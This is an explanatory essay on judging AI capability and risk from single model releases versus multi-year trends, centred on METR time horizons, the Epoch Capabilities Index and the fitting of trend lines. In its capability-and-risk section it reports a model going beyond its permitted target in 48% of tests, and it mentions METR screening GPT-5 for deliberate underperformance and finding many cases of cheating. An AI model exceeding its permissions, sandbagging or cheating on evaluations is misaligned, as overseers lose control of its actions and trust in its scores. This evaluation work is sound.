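# Judging AI risk from a single model release or from the trend across generations

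## What one release shows and what a trend shows

People who assess AI risk judge what AI systems can do from tests of a single model at its release, when the developer makes it available to the public or to selected customers, and from the trend in many models' scores over several years. Single models get most of the attention because releases are news. Some commentators took OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as a sign that progress had stalled, while other releases have caused alarm.

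After a launch, people tend to confuse three questions: what this model can do and whether it is dangerous, how fast capabilities are growing, and when a particular dangerous ability will arrive. Someone who concludes that advanced AI is decades away because a new chatbot is disappointing is answering a question about timing with evidence about what one model can do.

Testing a model can show what it can do without comparing it to other models. Ajeya Cotra gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR, a research nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, had 19 software tasks that it expected to take a human more than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. This is enough to establish that the model can do some tasks of this length, but not how fast AI capabilities are growing. Measuring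 that pace requires at least two models, and in practice a good many. Predicting when future models will reach a given ability also requires some reason to think the pace will hold.

Much of the debate about the pace of AI progress relies on two measures, the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each reduces a model's test results to one number so that models from different years can be plotted on the same chart.

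### Time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes METR's method, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a person takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model is expected to have a 50% chance of success.

The researchers first put together 170 tasks, mostly in software. In one of the shortest, the model has to find the shell script among four files, which takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs about thirty times faster takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers estimated the length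 of 21 tasks that had no usable time.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, working inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. Every run counted as a success or a failure. To these results the researchers fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. The probability of success is near 1 for short tasks and near 0 for long ones, and β sets how steeply it falls between them. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives a horizon at any other success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% were four to six times shorter than at 50%. Their 50% horizons ranged from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025.

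The time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes people, not by how long an AI can keep working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so they are closer to what a freelancer would need on the first day than to what someone who knows the code would need.

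The tasks also don't look much like ordinary work, which is messier and seldom comes with an automatic scorer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons forecasters extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report for real work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. This gap mainly undermines claims about how many hours of someone's job a model can do. The estimated pace of progress could still be right if both kinds of horizon grew at the same rate, but Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

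### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and most benchmarks are useful only for a limited time. Early models all score near zero and later ones all score near full marks, and in both cases the scores don't show which model is better. As a result, there is often no single benchmark that is useful for comparing models released several years apart. The research organisation Epoch AI addresses this by combining results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

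The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly expected scores rise with capability near that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one.

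A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the observed scores. If an old model and an intermediate one share a benchmark, and the intermediate one shares a harder benchmark with a new model, the old and new models can be placed on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

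Ho and colleagues admit that one number can't fully capture a model. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Still, a model's capability score predicted its time horizon fairly well (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect), which is somewhat reassuring because the two measures work so differently. But a high ECI doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

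### Doubling time and residuals

If the best horizon of any model rises from 1 hour in January to 8 hours the next January, it has doubled three times in twelve months, so the doubling time is four months. On an ordinary chart, this growth makes a curve that stays near zero and then rises steeply, and GPT-2's two seconds would be invisible next to o3's 110 minutes. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height, so steady doubling makes a straight line, and faster doubling makes a steeper one. ECI can be plotted on an ordinary axis because it rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the horizon, so steady progress adds a constant number of points per year.

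The trend line is the best fit to many models' scores plotted against their release dates. A model's residual is the distance between its score and the line's value for its release date. If the line in the toy case gives 8 hours and a new model scores 12, the residual is a factor of 1.5, or about 0.58 of a doubling. At four months per doubling, that model is a little over two months ahead of the trend. Residuals are much easier to judge in months, because "50% above trend" makes a two-month lead sound like a major breakthrough.

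The straightness of the line is a finding, since neither method uses release dates to calculate the scores, but its significance is less clear. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and take up the same height on the chart. Gregory Lewis goes further in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, suggesting that benchmark scores may only rank models, without showing how much better one is than another. If so, the scores can't be used to measure the pace of progress.

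That objection seems right about raw scores, where the step from 90% to 95% might be trivial or enormous. It is weaker against a scale in human hours, which has a meaning outside the test. Nguyen and Fithian plotted a measure of ability that isn't converted into human time, and after rescaling it was almost identical to METR's series. The steady rise therefore doesn't depend on using hours as the unit, although their measure is a statistical construction too.

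### From one score to a pace and a date

Single scores are very imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra reports a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about twelve times the bottom, or more than three and a half doublings, which would take over a year at the toy case's pace.

These errors distort the trend less than they distort any one model's horizon, because the models largely share them. If the eight-hour tasks in the collection happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the whole line moves up without getting steeper. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that after METR enlarged and repaired its task collection, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, yet the doubling time over the whole period since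 2019 stayed at 196 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of the human times and found that plausible errors could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The slope can still change over shorter periods. For the period since 2023, METR's new tasks cut the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131.

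A single new release is weak evidence of a trend's slope, and any pace estimated from it depends on where the count starts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above the company's earlier models on its in-house version of ECI. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports Anthropic's estimates that progress had become 1.86 times faster if the change began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times faster if it began with Opus 4.6, the next model in the series. Opus 4.7 then scored about one point above the old trend line, within its normal scatter, according to an Anthropic statement in the paper's discussion.

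Errors in the latest score and in the estimated pace of progress both affect forecast dates. If some dangerous ability appears at a horizon of one working month (167 hours), a model with an 8-hour horizon is about 4.4 doublings away, or 17 to 18 months at four months per doubling. If the latest model really has a horizon of 12 hours, the date comes forward by a little over two months, whereas if the doubling time is really seven months, the date moves back by more than a year. In this example, a surprising score matters far less than a modest mistake about the pace. Kwa and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to pace in 2025. Their long-run trend put month-long software tasks around mid-2029, while the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 put half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026. Most of their uncertainty, however, was about whether the trend would change and whether it held for real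 work.

A single release can settle when an ability arrives by showing that it is already here. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, advises governments to decide in advance which abilities will serve as triggers. One example is an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own. It could be hard to tell when a system has reached that point. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks, and in November 2026 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

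### Capability and risk

Time horizons and ECI measure capability, or what a model can do. The risk of harm also depends on how the model behaves, what safeguards surround it and who can use it.

Behaviour can improve while capability rises. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. It also reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. The older and weaker GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. On this evidence, the stronger model is safer to trust with a task, at least in the respect OpenAI tested. OpenAI designed the test with a past incident in mind, so the result is weaker evidence about situations unlike that incident.

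Developers define dangerous capabilities partly in terms of safeguards. In their published safety frameworks, as the industry body Frontier Model Forum describes them, developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk "in the absence of sufficient" safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. To test for this, evaluators can have novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without the model, and measure how much the model helps. Sarma and colleagues would also consider the conditions in which the model is released. A new hacking ability matters to the extent that it shifts the balance between attackers and defenders, which a benchmark score can't show.

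For the same reason, evaluators who want to judge one model's danger collect more than scores. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR assessed GPT-5 before its release. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, which it judged unlikely, though it found many cases of cheating. It also asked OpenAI a checklist of questions to find out whether anything might make the results misleading.

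Restricting access to a capable model can reduce some risks but not others. A commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses an unreleased system called Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how far a model could stand in for the company's own researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Keeping such a model inside the company keeps it away from outside criminals, but the company can still use it to speed up its research, and it won't appear in any trend that outsiders draw from releases.

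## Drawing the trend line

Anyone who draws a trend line for AI progress has to decide what to measure, which models to include, where to start and which curve to fit. Different choices can give quite different estimates of the rate of progress from much the same evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tries many combinations of four measures, four ways of selecting models and eight curves, and checks which curves best predict later scores.

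### The measure and its tasks

Epoch's first two measures are the ECI and METR's 50% time horizon, with the horizon on a logarithmic scale. The third combines models' answers to individual questions from several maths benchmarks, ranging from school competition problems to research-level ones. The fourth uses WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. The researchers used the same kind of formula for the maths and WeirdML results as for the ECI.

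The choice of measure affects which releases look like advances. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude models score higher on software benchmarks than their overall ECI would predict, and lower on maths, though the maths gap had shrunk to within one point for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic's releases have still generally looked further ahead on a chart of software skill than they would on a chart of mathematical skill.

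Even when the measure stays the same, the trend line depends on which tasks are used. In its January 2026 revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or were easy for a model to cheat on. METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had scored before. As a result, the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth from about 4.6 times a year to about 6.9.

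No model had changed. The revision lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones, so the two ends of the line moved apart:

| Model | Horizon on old tasks | Horizon on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
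| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the old tasks (4.7 doublings) and 61 times on the new tasks (5.9 doublings). The two models were released 29 months apart, so the estimated doubling time is about six months on the old tasks and about five on the new ones.

METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but found that this accounted for little of the difference. Its explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The estimated doubling time therefore depends partly on which tasks are used. The new figure falls inside the old estimate's uncertainty range of 129 to 211 days. But this is less reassuring than it seems, because METR calculated that range for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two sets overlap heavily.

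Errors in the lengths assigned to the longest tasks can tilt the trend line, since those tasks mainly affect the scores of recent models. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the time-horizon paper's main authors passes on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that if METR has consistently misjudged the length of long tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler describes another possible bias that the published data can't rule out. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look too short, and the real trend would be steeper than the chart shows.

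The statistical method can also affect the two ends of the trend line differently. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. An analysis METR (2026) published the same month examines errors in the estimated task lengths. Tasks that look exceptionally long often do so partly because someone overestimated them. Correcting for this would cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by perhaps 25 to 40% but make little difference to models before Opus 4.5, though these numbers are very uncertain. A 36% cut removes about two-thirds of a doubling, or less than three months of progress at 131 days per doubling. An error of that size could create or hide a change of pace over one year but matters much less over several years.

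METR's most recent update, from November 2026, uses a collection with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year. The drop from January's 131 days (4.3 months) may not mean that progress got faster during 2026, because the tasks changed as well as the models. January's revision alone had moved the doubling time by 34 days, more than the difference between the January and November figures.

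### Which models count

Epoch and METR usually fit the line to models that scored higher than every earlier release when they came out. This suits a question about the frontier, because companies also release small, cheap models that were never meant to be the best. But whether a model sets a record can depend on a difference much smaller than the error in its score, and METR writes in its note that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% above the previous best.

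Epoch AI therefore prepared each of its four datasets in four ways:

- **Record-setters** are the models that beat all earlier releases, with one data point for each.
- **Named releases** are the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. A disappointing flagship stays in this series even if it sets no record.
- **Daily maximum** gives every day a data point, equal to the best score that any model had reached by then. A record that stands for six months counts for far more than one that falls after a week.
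- **Daily interpolation** also has a point for every day, but draws a straight line from each record to the next instead of a step.

The last option accounts for how often companies release models. If they switch from large yearly improvements to small monthly ones, the chart shows more records, which can look like faster progress even when capability is rising at the same rate. Epoch's main conclusions held under all four methods, so its findings about acceleration don't seem to depend on this choice.

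None of these methods can include a model that nobody has tested. METR tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. After its May 2026 update, the list still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A missing model matters little if it was close to the trend, but if it was well above or below, the line will be too smooth.

Anyone drawing a trend line also has to decide how to treat outliers. Epoch AI's series on training compute tracks the amount of calculation used to train each model. Epoch excluded two of DeepMind's AlphaGo models, which play the board game Go, because they used far more compute than other models of their time.

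A single outlier can distort a trend line drawn only through record-setting models. Suppose a notable model appears every six months for four years, nine in all, and the compute trend doubles with each release. The fifth model is an outlier that uses sixteen times as much compute as the trend predicts. A line through all nine models still has the right slope, because an outlier in the middle only lifts the line. But none of the last four models beats the fifth, so a line through the record-setters uses only the first five. Compute then seems to double every 3.3 months instead of every six, and because the next two years bring no new record, growth wrongly appears to have sped up and then stopped.

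An outlier's position also matters. If the ninth model were the one with sixteen times the expected compute, even the line through all nine would be steeper, and the doubling time would fall from 6 months to 4.7. A new release is always at the end of the line, where an unusual score has the most influence on the slope.

Excluding the AlphaGo models is defensible because they were specialised game players, and the series is more useful as a guide to the large general models that followed. But excluding outliers could also hide a real change, since the line will always fit well if the analyst removes whatever lies far from it. Excluding models by type, such as systems that only play Go, is safer, preferably under a rule chosen before the analyst sees the scores.

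### Where the line starts

The start date can change the answer more than the revision of the tasks did. These are METR's doubling times from January 2026 for three starting points:

| Models since | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth in a year (new tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

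The first row is the same for both sets partly because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and kept their old scores.

In a year, a horizon of five hours would grow to about 18 hours at the first pace, 35 hours at the second and 87 hours at the third. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the best horizon at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the central forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace was real. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. By that estimate, more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the whole year had already happened.

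*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Greenblatt took this to mean that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, a smaller speedup than the strongest arguments for rapid progress that year had suggested.

A recent start date leaves out models such as GPT-2, which were built by methods that companies no longer use and are of little help in estimating how quickly companies now improve models. But it also leaves few data points, so an unusual score at either end can change the slope a great deal. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, METR's first report had already noted that the horizon might be doubling every three to five months since 2024, but only six data points supported the estimate. The post interprets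 the revised data as showing growth of about ten times a year. It also predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once a sizeable share of spending on compute goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update shows no such slowdown so far.

No start date suits every purpose. The long series is better evidence that rapid growth can last through several changes of method. A series that starts in 2023 seems more useful for forecasting the next year, as long as the forecaster didn't choose the date for the slope it gives. A line that begins just after a disappointing period, or ends just after an astonishing release, will be too steep.

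### The shape of the line

In 2025, METR compared three curves for models released from early 2019 to March 2025: exponential growth, growth by a constant number of minutes per year, and a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Exponential growth fitted much better than the other two. METR didn't use an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off, because it saw no sign of the slowing needed to estimate the ceiling.

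Epoch AI tested eight possibilities a year later. In the formulas below, y is the score on one of the measures, t is years since the first model in the series, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | The pace is constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models start at a different level and improve at a different pace |
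| Line with a possible break | One line, or two that meet | The pace changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The pace rises by the same percentage every year |
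| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite on a particular date |

For the time horizon, which is already on a logarithmic scale, the exponential curve means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

In 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch admits that the distinction isn't clean, since several things changed within a few months: models wrote out their reasoning, companies used much more reinforcement learning, and models used more compute when answering. The split can show that something changed around then, but not which of these was responsible.

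A flexible curve can usually fit old data closely, but that doesn't guarantee it will predict anything. Epoch therefore fitted each curve to only the early part of a series and measured how far its predictions were from the later scores. It then added the next data point, refitted the curve and repeated the test until the data ran out. The tests began with data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for maths and January 2025 for WeirdML. The researchers had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors in predicting the next six months.

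Epoch also checked whether the best-performing curve depended on a few data points. For the series of releases, it removed each model in turn. For the daily series, it removed each stretch containing a tenth of the data in turn. If another curve did better in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch counted it among the best performers too. Epoch acknowledges that this is a rough method rather than a formal statistical test.

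Three of the four measures (the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index) showed strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a single line from 2023. The reasoning split did best across the three. Reasoning models began at a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch says it can't give a precise growth rate because several of the other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures.

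WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted them best. One possible reason is that companies haven't concentrated their recent training on tasks that allow five attempts and no tools. Another is that the series has only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so even a real change might not show up.

These tests are good evidence that a single straight line from 2023 is out of date for the three measures, but weaker evidence for using the reasoning split to forecast. When Epoch drew the two lines, it already knew that reasoning models had turned out to be important. A forecaster in early 2024 wouldn't have known this, and couldn't have found the slope of the reasoning line by fitting a curve to the models of the time, because that line had barely started. Forecasters will face the same problem the next time the method changes.

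Beyond a year or so, the forecast starts to depend mostly on which curve is chosen. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models to METR's data and found that they explained it about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR's note gives the example of a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI timelines. The model includes a number for how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes, and changing that number can move the predicted date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The existing data contain little information about what the number should be.

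### Steps of unequal size

All of these curves treat equal distances on the vertical axis as equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis tests this for the time horizon. METR's formula for the chance p that a model completes a task of length t can be rewritten as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α stands for the model's ability. The formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a curve that can be steep in some places and almost flat in others. All 26 AI systems share the same f, so it works like a conversion table from human time to difficulty for AI.

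When fitted to METR's 228 tasks, f was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. To check whether f was just fitting noise more closely, the researchers held out groups of related tasks and predicted the results on them. Their version did better than the best of METR's formulas on all twelve scores they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era. Some of the corrected horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly the same.

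The flat stretch matters for comparing the pace of 2023 and 2024 with the pace since, but it matters less for the recent part of the line. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Their warning about longer tasks matters more for forecasts. METR's January collection had no tasks over about 30 hours, and there is no reason to expect the relation between human time and difficulty to stay straight beyond that. If tasks of one to four weeks turned out to be about equally hard for AI, a small improvement in ability would let a model complete tasks across that whole range, and the chart would show a large jump. If difficulty rose unusually fast in that range, steady progress would look like a stall. This is worth checking because METR moved to much longer tasks in November, and a straight line on the old tasks can't show how difficulty changes on longer ones.

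### Work that a computer can mark

The main objection to all these trend lines is that they may accurately record progress on work that a computer can check but be a poor guide to progress on everything else. METR designed its original tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria for automatic scoring. This makes testing cheaper and more consistent, but it also makes the tasks resemble the ones that companies use in reinforcement learning, where a computer has to mark a very large number of attempts. Programming and mathematics suit this kind of training, but choosing a promising research direction doesn't, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

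Both organisations accept much of this. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and maths, which companies have deliberately targeted, and that the speed-up may be less general than its headline figures suggest. WeirdML's tasks are also scored automatically, yet it showed no acceleration. Perhaps companies' choice of training tasks matters as much as whether a computer can score them, though the WeirdML series is short.

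METR's note argues that because companies can train on anything a computer can grade, tests made of gradable tasks will overstate real-world performance unless those tasks are more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve. The note still supports the measured rate of improvement on software and research tasks, but many readers of the chart have drawn a broader conclusion from it.

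One reply is that METR found exponential growth in several other fields when it applied the same method to them. The horizons for maths were similar to those for software, though those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. A critic of METR's chart, writing at the AI news site Transformer, answers that these trends aren't independent evidence, because many of the task times are annotators' guesses instead of measurements, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies tune their models for all of these benchmarks. This criticism seems fair. If every benchmark over-represents work that companies can train on, progress could be slower elsewhere even though the benchmarks agree.

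A better test is to give models work that requires judgement. METR did this in its November update, with tasks relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. This fits the gap in horizons that Naam found between benchmarks and companies' internal work.

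METR's assessments of individual models show the same unevenness. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but limited that judgement to verifiable tasks.

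This weakens the trend as evidence about some risks more than others. A trend based on checkable tasks is directly relevant to breaking into computer systems, because an attack either succeeds or fails. It is less informative about when AI systems could run a research programme without people, because much of the difficulty there is deciding what is worth doing.

Models are improving at judgement as well. Newsroom America reports that METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below" it. However, two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and they don't show whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding or just as fast from a lower starting point. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard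 to verify.

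## What can distort a single release

A model can land well above or below the trend line for reasons unrelated to how fast AI is improving. The same model can get a very different score if the test uses a different set of tasks or a different formula. The company's choices about how large a model to release, when, and to whom can also move a release off the trend line.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows how unstable one score can be. On 20 February 2026, METR put its time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. Eleven days later, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. In May, METR said only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55.

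### Where the wide intervals come from

METR calculates these intervals by resampling. It randomly draws groups of similar tasks from its collection, then tasks within each group, then the model's attempts at those tasks. It fits a new curve to this sample, records the horizon, and repeats the process. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results, so it shows how much the horizon might have changed if METR had written a different set of similar tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

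The choice of tasks matters so much because only a few are informative about any one model, namely those near the length at which it starts to fail. A strong model solves nearly all the short tasks, so another hundred would hardly change its horizon. For Mythos Preview, METR had only five tasks out of 228 that take a person 16 hours or more, and none over 30 hours. Upper limits such as 66 or 98 hours therefore come from extending a fitted curve well past the longest task. Adding long tasks helps. When METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

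METR was already short of long tasks in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that METR had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which that year's best models had their horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but none of the six lasting two to four hours, and the fitted curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. Most of those six were hacking contests. The post guesses that Anthropic had been careful about training its models to hack. If so, a safety policy may have lowered the model's score for software work in general.

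Estimates of how long tasks take humans add more error. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of task lengths come from an expert's judgement instead of timed attempts. According to METR, 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four of the task's true length, and 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three. The published intervals ignore this uncertainty, but ErnestScribbler found that including it widens them by only 14%. How METR handles failed attempts may matter more. METR leaves them out because people often failed for unrelated reasons, but ErnestScribbler found that taking them into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's own adjustment for overestimated long tasks lowers recent horizons, so it's unclear whether the headline figures are too high or too low.

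Luck in individual runs is a smaller problem, because a model's repeated runs on the same task mostly agree. All of a model's runs on a task have the same result in 83% of cases, while Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this would happen in about 60% of cases if the runs were independent. A model that fails a task once will therefore probably fail it again, and extra runs on the same tasks are mostly redundant.

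The software around the model can also change its score. In January 2026, METR compared its old and new testing systems on the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR suspects that the old scaffold suited o3 and GPT-4o slightly better. But on the enlarged task collection, o3's horizon was almost the same under both systems (116 and 119 minutes), so some of the earlier difference was probably noise.

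### How the formula affects the score

METR fits a single curve to a model's performance on tasks ranging from three seconds to twenty hours, so results on short tasks can change the estimate of a long horizon. The mistake METR corrected in March worked this way. Its fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks, and a shallower curve through those successes takes longer to fall to 50%. The penalty therefore lengthened the horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones.

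Even without the penalty, the horizon estimate is sensitive to failures on very short tasks. The formula predicts almost certain success on these tasks, but real models occasionally fail them, and a few failures are enough to flatten the curve. METR tested this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

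METR then tried other curves. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A simple formula with the same slope for all models best predicted results on unseen tasks.

The 80% horizon is especially doubtful for a single model. Moss argues that METR's published 80% figures are about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. METR's alternative curves mostly suggest that the published figures are too low. Moss adds that even a tenfold error would move forecast dates by no more than about a year, because it lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope.

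A handful of tasks can affect a model's measured horizon as much as the formula does. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and for most models leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%. For Opus 4.6 it cuts the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from removing RE-Bench, which consists of five machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, training a small chatbot, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. These are optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at. The scores therefore look legitimate, but the headline horizon still depends heavily on five tasks of one kind.

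### Converting an error into calendar time

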